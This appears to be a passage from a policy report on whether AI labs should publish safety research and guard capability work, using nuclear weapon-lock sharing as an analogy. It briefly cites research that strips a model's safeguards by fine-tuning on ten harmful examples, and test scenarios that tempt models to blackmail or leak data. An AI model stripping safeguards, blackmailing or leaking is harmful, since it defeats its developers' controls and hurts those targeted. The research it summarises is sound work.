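Staff who change companies spread knowledge of both safety and capabilities. Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems until he resigned in May 2024. He joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

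These figures count people and don't measure how much a new employer learned from them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a lab there has few ways to prevent such moves.

### Do rivals use what others publish?

A published safety method spills over only if someone else uses it. The clearest example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. Trout notes that firms have refined the method extensively and that it remains central to the most advanced systems.

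Anthropic's Constitutional AI also reached a competitor. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used the approach to train its V3 model, and that this improved the model's scores in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek presented the result as a gain in quality, which suggests that labs adopt a safety method most readily when it also improves the product. The next section discusses whether such methods count as safety research.

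Labs also use tests written by others. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have included its results in their system cards. Because Apollo uses its methods at both labs, neither has to give its own tests to a competitor.

There is no established measure of how much of one lab's safety research another lab uses, so any value of σ in a model is an assumption. Citation counts would not measure this, because a lab can cite a method without using it or use a method without disclosing it. System cards could help if every lab listed which outside tests and training methods it had used and which it had tried and abandoned. Labs are now most likely to report the safety methods that worked, and there is almost no record of methods that every rival ignored.

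## Can safety research be published without helping capabilities?

The publish-and-secure policy requires someone to classify each research result as safety or capability before it leaves the lab. Publishing a safety result that also speeds up training leaks capability knowledge, while withholding one because it looks like capability research leaves rivals' systems more dangerous than they had to be. Labs also have reasons to classify results dishonestly. A company can look responsible by calling a capability result "safety", or excuse keeping a safety result to itself by calling it "capability".

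Outsiders would struggle to check whether research is for safety or capabilities. Gan notes that regulators can detect and count computing power, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. Labs also find this hard. Anthropic's 2026 estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

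### The claim that they are separate

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) called performance and safety "two different research streams" in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a 2023 workshop that OpenAI ran with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They concluded that rival states could cooperate on safety while limiting access to performance research. In their example, a language model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, and its refusal to give details about building a bomb is a safety measure. They also thought this separation explained why companies were often willing to release their safety tests.

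Their main argument is that a model's performance can improve while its safety hardly changes. That may be true, but the policy depends on the reverse, that a safety method can spread without improving performance. One of their own footnotes casts doubt on this. Its examples of interpretability and alignment research include a paper that most people would call capability research. The paper is on *least-to-most prompting*, which gets a model to split a hard problem into easier ones and solve them in order. On a test of following unfamiliar combinations of commands, the method raised a model's accuracy from 16% to at least 99%.

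### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method that belongs to both safety and capabilities research. The influential 2017 version came from researchers who were worried about safety, because it is hard to write a formula for what people want, and a powerful system that pursues a bad formula could do harm. In one experiment, a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing about 900 pairs of short video clips of the robot, which took less than an hour. Nobody had described the backflip in code.

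In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 language model and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, this extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI presented the work as alignment research, and the new models were also more truthful. That November it released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months later.

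Whether this counts as a leak of capability depends partly on what "capability" means. OpenAI reported in 2023 that human feedback had not significantly changed GPT-4's exam results, which came mainly from the earlier stage of training on text. The method taught the model little new, but it made the model's knowledge easier to use and therefore to sell, and revenue pays for bigger models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives human feedback as its example of a safety technique with "capability externalities".

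Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in 2023. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, so companies would have had useful chatbots anyway. He also thought that withholding the method would only have hidden how capable the models already were, making later progress more abrupt. Critics reply that ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, and that even a small acceleration matters if safety research needs time. Neither side can show what would have happened if the researchers had kept the method secret.

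Labs seem to adopt safety methods most readily when the methods also improve their products, as human feedback and Constitutional AI did. The safety results that rivals are most likely to adopt are therefore probably also the ones most likely to improve their capabilities.

### Should labs publish interpretability research?

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It could help developers find out whether a model is deceiving them, even when its answers look fine. But understanding how a model works may also help people build a more capable one.

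Interpretability research can become a tool for capability research within months. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, small mechanisms inside language models that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in a text and copy what came next. Later that year, the designers of a new type of language model called H3 used a task based on induction heads to find out what rival designs lacked, and changed their own design accordingly.

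Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argued in 2023 that researchers should stop publishing interpretability work if it begins to reveal how to advance capabilities. On this view, results that explain little are safe to publish, but the danger grows as the research succeeds, because a result that explains a lot may help someone building the next model more than someone checking the current one.

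Supporters of publication answer that the field is small and needs outsiders. University researchers can't build on methods they have never seen, and nobody can trust a lab's claim to have looked inside its model and found nothing wrong unless others can test the technique. Supporters also doubt that understanding models adds much to capability, since most progress has come from larger models and more computing power. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this, reporting a correlation of 0.97 between the computing power used to train language models and their general capability. However, the models in the study ranged from tiny to large. Computing power explains less of the difference between leading labs that have similar amounts of it, and the race between those labs matters most here.

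In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They thought there was no general answer, so their approach requires a judgement about each result. The researchers making that judgement usually know their own field best, but they also benefit from publishing.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

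Ren and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these scores into the single scale that best captured the differences between the models. This scale accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, so that the most capable model is the least safe.

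| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers like those people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
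| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks that a program generates | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The first four benchmarks in the table correlate with capability at least as strongly as capability tests correlate with each other, which is 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues, who treat correlations below 0.4 as low, concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They call presenting a capability gain as progress on safety *safetywashing*, and blame it on public relations, competition for grants, and a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

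Small differences in how safety is measured can change the answer. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a calibration error to a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time but always gives 80%. The calibration error is 0 for the first model and (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 for the second. The penalties are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second model therefore gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.10 against 0.24, although it is worse calibrated. Across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

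Under the publish-and-secure policy, a lab therefore cannot safely publish every method that raises a "safety" score, because on half of these benchmarks a method could raise the score by making the model more capable. But the correlations compare finished models, so they do not measure spillover when a rival adopts a published method. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. A comparison of existing tests cannot support the study's harshest conclusion, that theorising about alignment is a counterproductive guide to safety research.

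### What later studies found

The benchmarks and models in that study are now old, and later studies have mostly found a weaker link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's ranking on LMArena. It uses that ranking to measure capability, but about a year earlier Ren and colleagues had included the same leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena, among the alignment benchmarks they used to measure safety.

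Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The usual score, F1, correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe correlated with it at only 0.16. F1 is also easy to game, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models.

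The same study found a hint that more knowledgeable models behave worse. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the correlation between good behaviour and knowledge was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory. They had already seen another correlation, −0.64 among seven models, disappear when the sample grew to 18.

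Among newer models too, greater capability doesn't always come with better harm avoidance. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on scenarios about human rights in people's lives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 0.54 higher on capability than any other model, but it was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 lower.

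These results support half of the 2023 workshop's claim, that performance can rise without safety improving. There is less evidence about whether safety work can spread without raising performance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than general improvement would predict, so at least some safety methods have effects that capability research doesn't produce. A direct test would apply each published method to the same model and measure the model's capability before and after. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it compared GPT-4's exam results with and without human feedback, but the exams didn't measure the gain in usefulness that made the method valuable.

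### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperation on AI safety between governments that distrust each other. The joint research might advance everyone's capabilities, including dangerous ones. It might help the rival more than it helps the leader. A government might have to reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in its power grid or computer networks, to study how AI could attack them. And a dishonest partner might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in shared software.

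They then judge four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about an AI system) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
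| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of abilities and behaviour) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research is well suited to sharing because both sides can agree in advance on what to check. A method for confirming how much computing power a country used to train a model reveals nothing about how to train a better one. Developing the method may still be sensitive, since inspectors in a data centre could learn what hardware it contains and how its owners protect it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and paying people to find hidden flaws.

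Sharing tests of dangerous abilities risks advancing capabilities, because testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A government that shared its best testing techniques might therefore be sharing capability research. Tests for biased answers carry less of this risk.

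These ratings are expert judgements about four broad areas. Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, and they stress that governments should not rule out joint work on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols get the lowest ratings largely because they contain what both sides already know. For the same reason, sharing them probably raises σ only slightly. The ratings also omit training methods such as human feedback, which can directly change how a model behaves.

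### When safety work also speeds up the lab that does it

Gan's model of how a single lab should divide its computing power shows why it matters to know how much safety and capability research overlap. In the model, a regulator decides what shares go to capability research, safety research and customers before it knows how safety research works. The regulator may cut the services that customers would otherwise receive during the takeoff period by at most 11.5%, and may delay any advance in capability by at most 12 months.

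Gan tries 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In three of them, each unit of computing power spent on safety also does the work of 0.2 units of capability research. For each assumption, Gan compares the regulator's fixed rule with the best rule for a regulator who knew that assumption was true. The fixed rule adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe when safety and capability research don't overlap, but as much as 5.9 points when they do.

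Most of that loss is a missed chance to reduce risk. In the case where customers can use all the computing power freed when the takeoff period ends, the regulator's rule puts 50% of computing power into capability research and 14.5% into safety. In Gan's scenario, this leaves a 58.1% chance of catastrophe without overlap and 58.7% with it, but a regulator who knew about the overlap could have cut the risk to 53.2%. Because the safety work does part of the capability work, the lab could put about 48% into capability research and still match its original timetable. Customers would also lose less from delay, so the regulator could take more computing power from them for safety within the same limit.

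Learning whether the overlap exists would remove the largest gap, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.9 points. This comparison assumes the regulator can get a perfect answer for free, but nobody has such an answer today.

The overlap between safety and capabilities research helps the regulator here because there is no rival to use the capability that safety research produces. In a race, publishing the research would give rivals that capability too.

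### When publishing still lowers the risk

Suppose that a fraction f of each published safety result also works as capability research. The leading lab has done R units of safety research and is L units of capability ahead. If its rival can use a share σ of the safety research, the rival gains fσR units of capability. The share of the lead that leaks away is then

κ = fσR/L,

plus whatever leaks in other ways. The two spillover rates now rise together. With f = 0.2 and R half as large as L, raising σ from 0 to 1 also raises κ from 0 to 0.1.

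Suppose that the leader's precautions shrink in proportion when its lead shrinks, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and that the leader would have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster if it published nothing. The follower will finish its own system later, which could also cause a disaster. Publishing the safety research halves the follower's risk, either from 50% to 25% or from 10% to 5%. The table shows the chance that at least one of the two causes a disaster, with R still half of L and σ = 1 when the leader publishes.

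| Leader's choice | Share of lead lost (κ) | Follower's risk would be 50% | Follower's risk would be 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 0 | 60% | 28% |
| Publishes, no overlap (f = 0) | 0 | 40% | 24% |
| Publishes, f = 0.2 | 0.1 | 46% | 32% |
| Publishes, f = 0.5 | 0.25 | 55% | 43% |
| Publishes, f = 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 62% |

Publishing lowers the overall risk if the leader loses a smaller share of its lead than

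1 − (follower's chance of avoiding disaster before) / (its chance after).

For the dangerous follower this is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or a third, so the leader should publish if f is below about 0.67. For the careful follower it is about 5%, so the leader should publish only if f is below about 0.11. A paper could therefore be worth publishing if the nearest rival is reckless but not if it is careful.

A leader whose lead is longer than it needs for full precautions can publish more freely, because it can lose a little of that lead and still take them. If the follower will never finish a system, publishing any result that overlaps with capability research only shortens the lead. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the follower uses the extra capability to build a more dangerous system, or responds to the extra safety by taking more risk. Either would lower the amount of overlap the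 leader could accept.

Overlap between safety and capability research matters less when labs are equal, because neither has a lead to lose. Suppose that in the two-lab model a fifth of safety research also counts as capability research, both for the lab that does it and for a rival that can use it. With secret capability research and full enmity, sharing all safety research raises the winner's chance of avoiding disaster from 31% to 38%, compared with 25% to 33% without overlap. The chances are higher with overlap, whether or not labs share, because safety research slows a lab down less, so each lab does more of it.

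## What happened when nuclear rivals considered sharing safety technology?

Safety knowledge is easiest to separate from capability knowledge when the safety feature is a separate part. A *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, is nearly a separate part and adds nothing to the weapon's explosive power. The United States also had reason to want its enemies to use such locks, since one Soviet officer firing without orders could have started a nuclear war. It told the Soviet Union about the locks in 1962, but decades later it declined to help China and Pakistan build them.

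### Why the United States built the locks

The first worry was about allies' access to American nuclear weapons. By 1960 the United States had placed them in Europe for NATO allies' aircraft and missile crews to use in a war. American soldiers kept formal custody, but at some bases only one sentry stood beside an allied aircraft carrying an American bomb. That year the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw nuclear weapons, asked weapons scientists Harold Agnew and John Foster to look into locks for the weapons. After its members inspected NATO bases that winter, the committee recommended electronic locks to the president.

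John F. Kennedy halted further transfers of nuclear weapons to the allies until planning to install the locks was under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In June 1962 he ordered locks for every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO. The order and a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, appear in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

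Wiesner set out four possible aims for the weapon locks, from easiest to hardest: to stop a deranged individual, to meet the legal requirement of American control, to stop American or allied troops from firing without permission in a crisis, and to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter the troops. They could not fully achieve the last aim until engineers developed weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. He estimated that the full programme would cost $23.4 million and expected to complete it by August 1964.

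The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Officials changed the lock's name from "prohibited action link" to one that sounded less restrictive. Wiesner replied that commanders at any level could hold the code. In an emergency, they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then fire as quickly as before. The lock therefore reduced readiness only if the government chose to keep the code further from the weapon.

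### How a PAL works

A nuclear weapon must go through a sequence of electrical steps before it can explode. A permissive action link (PAL) blocks that sequence until someone enters the correct code. Wiesner proposed an electro-mechanical lock for most bombs and longer-range missiles. For bombs that engineers could not quickly convert, he proposed a combination lock over the socket for the *arming plug*, which the weapon needed to work.

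Early electro-mechanical versions used one four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. A thief with enough time could try them all, so later versions accepted longer codes and blocked further attempts after a few wrong ones.

Wiesner also recommended building an improved lock into the electronics of all future weapons. A lock that covers a socket is easy to describe without describing the bomb. A lock inside the electronics is harder to bypass but also harder to share, because an engineer needs to know much more about the weapon to design one.

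### Telling the Soviet Union

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He published the speech the following year as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*. The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet officials to hear about the locks and consider installing their own. It disclosed how the locks worked in principle but kept the engineering secret.

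The United States could also gain from the speech even if no Soviet engineer acted on it, because it gave the Soviet government information about American intentions. Soviet leaders feared that West Germany would gain control of nuclear weapons, and a lock whose code the Americans held made that less likely.

The Soviet Union needed better controls. The short-range nuclear weapons it had sent to Cuba had no coded locks, so only orders prevented local commanders from using them. It later fitted coded devices to its long-range missiles. The American disclosure raised the safety spillover rate σ, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to this change. The Soviet government distrusted its own officers, so it had its own reasons to want locks.

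### Why some help needs more trust

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that a government may want its rival's weapons to be safe but be unable to help because of what the help would reveal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the study as identifying two conditions that affect these decisions, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. Sharing more complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation, during which each side risks exposing sensitive information.

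The difference is clearest in another safety feature, *one-point safety*. American designers require that if a warhead's conventional explosive goes off at any single point, as it might in a fire, the chance of a nuclear explosion larger than four pounds of TNT is below one in a million. Whether a warhead meets this standard depends on how its explosive and nuclear material fit together, which is one of its most secret details. An adviser cannot fix a rival's warhead without learning that arrangement, and may reveal how American warheads work while explaining the problem.

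Advisers can reveal less by answering questions than by giving lectures. In *The Covert French Connection* (1989), Richard Ullman described how American officials helped France's nuclear programme in the 1970s through "negative guidance". French scientists said what they planned to try, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This method limits how much information advisers give away, but the amount can still be significant, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from about a million. France was also an ally, so the Americans could tolerate some leakage.

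The two conditions lead to different outcomes in the four main cases.

| Recipient | Help considered | What it would take | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | A public description | Described it openly |
| Russia, 1990s | Warhead safety and security | Long exchanges between weapons scientists | Cooperated within agreed limits |
| China, 1990s | Coded locks and related safety technology | Similar exchanges, with less trust | Declined |
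| Pakistan, after 2001 | Coded locks and protection of nuclear sites | For the locks, knowledge of each other's weapons | Withheld the locks, paid for other security |

In the Russian case, trust between scientists helped the two countries cooperate on warhead safety. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure underground nuclear explosions, so that both governments could check treaty limits. Staff at the two countries' weapons laboratories got to know each other and kept working together after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1994, the governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. The United States also paid for safer railcars and containers to move Russian weapons, which required far less discussion of what was inside the weapons.

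### China and Pakistan

China sought American help with the safety of its warheads in the 1990s, including coded locks, and the United States declined. American officials feared that useful help would expose weapon design. The two countries' laboratories did work together on the less sensitive problem of guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and held a demonstration in Beijing in 1998. That exchange collapsed after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

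Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists or rebellious officers might get hold of one. David Sanger and William Broad (2007) reported in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons. The money paid for training and for equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and detectors, but the Bush administration decided not to share permissive action links (PALs), which prevent a weapon from being used without a code.

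Part of the reason was legal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a weapon before 1967, and it forbids those states to help anyone else make one. American officials also feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistan objected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable its arsenal. A recipient has reason to refuse a safety device it cannot inspect thoroughly, but a thorough inspection would reveal how the device works. Pakistani officials later said that they had developed a coded system of their own.

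Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but four cases are too few to test it firmly. The technology was similar in the Russian and Chinese cases, so their different outcomes suggest that trust matters. The Soviet case suggests that a simple idea can pass between governments that trust each other very little. But in the Pakistani case, the treaty would have been an obstacle even if the technology had been simple, and the Chinese case ended in a spying scandal that would probably have stopped most kinds of cooperation.

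### Did safer weapons encourage wider deployment?

One objection to helping a rival was that safer weapons might tempt it to deploy more of them or keep them readier to fire, a form of risk compensation. Pakistan was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles, which slows a launch but makes theft or unauthorised use difficult. With reliable locks on the warheads, its generals might have felt able to keep assembled weapons near the border. In *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996), Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou modelled a related dilemma, in which help that makes a new arsenal safer may also encourage other states to acquire their own.

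The clearest evidence of such an effect comes from the United States. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies partly because he doubted that anyone controlled them properly, and the plan to fit them with locks removed that reason. In March 1963 the National Security Council gave the lock programme the highest national priority (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). The American nuclear stockpile in Europe grew from roughly 3,000 weapons when Kennedy took office to a peak of about 7,300 in 1971.

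If the risk of unauthorised use is proportional to the number of weapons, the locks had to cut the risk per weapon by almost 60% to keep the total risk from rising. They may well have done so, but nobody knows what the risk was before or after they were installed. NATO already planned to rely heavily on nuclear weapons, so the locks did not necessarily cause the growth in their number, and at most removed one reason to stop it.

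There is no comparable sign that the American disclosure made the Soviet Union bolder. The Soviets kept control of the warheads meant for their Warsaw Pact allies. The United States withheld its locks from Pakistan, but Pakistan still tested a short-range nuclear missile for battlefield use in 2011, so refusing to share did not prevent the kind of deployment that critics of sharing feared.

Locks can also fail to change behaviour because nobody wants to use them. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for America's main land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that after the missiles got coded locks, the Air Force kept every code at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks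 made little difference for years.

Some officials also doubted whether locks dealt with the most likely danger. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of the National Security Archive's commentary, reports that an official named Pender pointed out that a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main motive. The commentary adds that a lock would not stop a field commander who already had the code from using a weapon too early.

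### What carries over to AI

These cases suggest that rivals can most easily share the general idea of a safety measure, and that engineers who already build the dangerous technology can work out much of the rest. An AI lab could tell competitors that it tests for a particular kind of deception and describe what the test looks for, much as McNaughton described the locks. Helping a rival apply the test to an unreleased model is more like repairing a rival's warhead, because the helper must learn about the model or expose its own methods. Sometimes the test itself is sensitive, as Bucknall and colleagues note of tests for whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons.

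RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the locks on nuclear weapons. The United States may again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest, but helping China make its AI safer might also advance its capabilities. It may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents. RAND also emphasises that earlier contact between experts made later cooperation possible, so avoiding all technical work could make it harder to help in an emergency.

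Such contact is easy to lose. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue that NTI helped host.

The comparison with AI is weakest for the simplest locks. A PAL can be added to a finished bomb without changing the explosion. Filters that check an AI model's inputs and outputs are similar, and developers could share their design without revealing how they trained the model. But much of a model's safety comes from training, which changes the same weights that hold its abilities, so there is no separate part to share.

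Safety training is also easier to remove than a PAL is to bypass. One weapons designer, quoted in a talk by the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes removing most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful training examples, for less than $0.20. A lock controls who can use a weapon, which has no goals of its own. It is therefore a closer match for protecting a model from theft than for preventing the model from pursuing goals its developers never intended.

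Both superpowers already had large arsenals when McNaughton spoke, so describing the locks could not help either of them get the bomb first. AI developers are still competing to build more powerful systems, and a shared safety method might save a rival research time. In 1962 only four countries had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union owned most of those outside American control. But AI safety knowledge would have to reach many companies in several countries, including some that have not yet started.

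Governments also controlled what nuclear scientists could disclose, so a single administration could publish the idea of a lock and withhold its design. Private AI companies can publish without government permission, they lose staff to competitors, and they have commercial reasons to hide faults. An agreement between two governments would not by itself determine what those companies share.

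## Is publishing safety work and securing capabilities the best policy?

The case for publishing safety work and securing capabilities is that sharing a safety method makes a rival's disaster less likely, while guarding capability research preserves a lead that the lab can use to proceed more cautiously. Gan's simulation of a leading and a following country supported each claim separately, provided that the leader used its lead to slow down.

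The policy works as intended only if rivals use what the leading lab publishes, the published work does little to advance capabilities, the lab uses its lead to work on safety, and rivals don't respond by taking more risk. Any of these conditions can fail. The alternatives are to publish everything, to share with selected parties, to give rivals capabilities in exchange for restraint, or to tie safety research to an enforceable limit.

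### Publishing everything

Unlike publishing safety work and securing capabilities, general openness spreads power. If every developer has the same algorithms, a single company is less likely to control advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this reason in 2015 for helping to found OpenAI.

Bostrom argues that openness takes away the leader's freedom to be careful. Suppose that controlling an advanced system takes six months of extra work, which can start only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still be first. If rivals have read all its research and cut the lead to two months, the developer must skip the work or let someone else win. A short lead is also a problem if safe systems perform worse. A developer far ahead could use a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one until engineers found a better method, but a developer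 in a close race could not.

Openness also brings in more competitors, and a single one willing to go ahead without safeguards is enough to cause harm. If each independently has a 10% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

General openness may also help capability research more than safety research. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a push for openness would change little for them. Suppose two labs each do 10 units of safety research and 10 units of capability research, and each lab already learns 80% of the other's safety research but only 40% of its capability research. If openness raises both rates to 90%, the total safety research available to each lab, counting its own, rises by about 6%, while the total capability research rises by about 36%.

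One reply is that many AI systems of similar strength would keep each other in check, so a single failure of control would do limited damage. But developers who build on the same published code may copy the same flaw into every system. Bostrom could not say whether openness would make the world's AI systems more or less varied.

The model of two equal labs gave a more favourable result, because capability spillovers reduced what either lab could gain by racing. Bostrom's argument applies to a leader that could lose its lead.

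Guarding capabilities has a drawback that neither model includes. Bostrom notes that AI researchers, especially talented young ones, prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. A lab that forbids publication may therefore lose staff, and their knowledge, to its rivals.

### When publication helps attackers

Published research also reaches people who want to do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing helps defenders more than attackers. The most important factors are whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, and whether defenders can find a fix and spread it easily.

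Suppose 100 criminals want to exploit a weakness, 20 of them would find it on their own, and nobody will fix it until someone publishes it. After publication, all 100 criminals know about the weakness, but so do the people who can fix it. If the fix protects 95% of targets, about 5 criminals succeed instead of 20. If it protects only 30%, about 70 succeed. With these numbers, publication reduces crime only if the fix protects more than 80% of targets.

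Software flaws often pass this test because a company can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks often fail it. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses AI misuse exploits, like flaws in physical locks, are often hard to fix. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. The text generators they discussed were much weaker than current systems, but their reasoning about fixes does not depend on a particular model.

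Their argument for guarding capabilities also applies to some safety research. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that wrote fake news, along with a detector for such articles. When they used the detector to remove the articles it could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger with a copy of the detector could do the same, so publishing a detector may help forgers as well as the people trying to stop them.

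The case for publishing safety research is stronger for research that prevents accidents than for research that prevents deliberate misuse, because a developer who learns of a dangerous fault in its own system usually wants to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could also delay publishing a flawed technology until they have corrected it.

### Sharing with a few, or sharing later

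A lab can publish a result in stages, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake articles and reviews. It released smaller versions first and held back the largest. Two master's students at Brown University built their own copy of the largest version to show that delay was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a lab should consider everyone who might misuse a result, not only the most capable. Publication makes the most difference to people who could use a result but could not have discovered it. Who benefits also depends on what the lab publishes. Ideas mostly help strong researchers, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the computing power.

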